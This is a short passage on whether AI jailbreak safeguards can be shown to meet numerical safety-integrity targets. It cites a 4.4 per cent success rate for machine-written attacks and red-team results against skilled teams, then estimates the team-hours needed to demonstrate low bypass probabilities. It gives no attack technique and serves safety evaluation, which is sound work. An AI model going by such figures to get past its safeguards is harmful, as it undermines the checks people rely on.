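Whether anyone could show that a safeguard meets a numerical target depends on the attacker. Anthropic reported that 4.4 per cent of machine-written attacks succeeded, which falls in the SIL 1 band of 1 to 10 per cent. AISI's results do not support assigning any SIL band against a skilled team with enough time.

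A developer could make a narrower claim and test it directly, such as that a team of a certain skill has less than a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards in 40 hours. About 30 teams would have to try and fail, for a total of 1,200 hours of testing. Showing a chance below one in 100 would take 300 teams and 12,000 hours, and the 10^-4 in the worked example would take 30,000 teams and 1.2 million hours. Even if each team were a single person, that would be about 600 years of full-time work.
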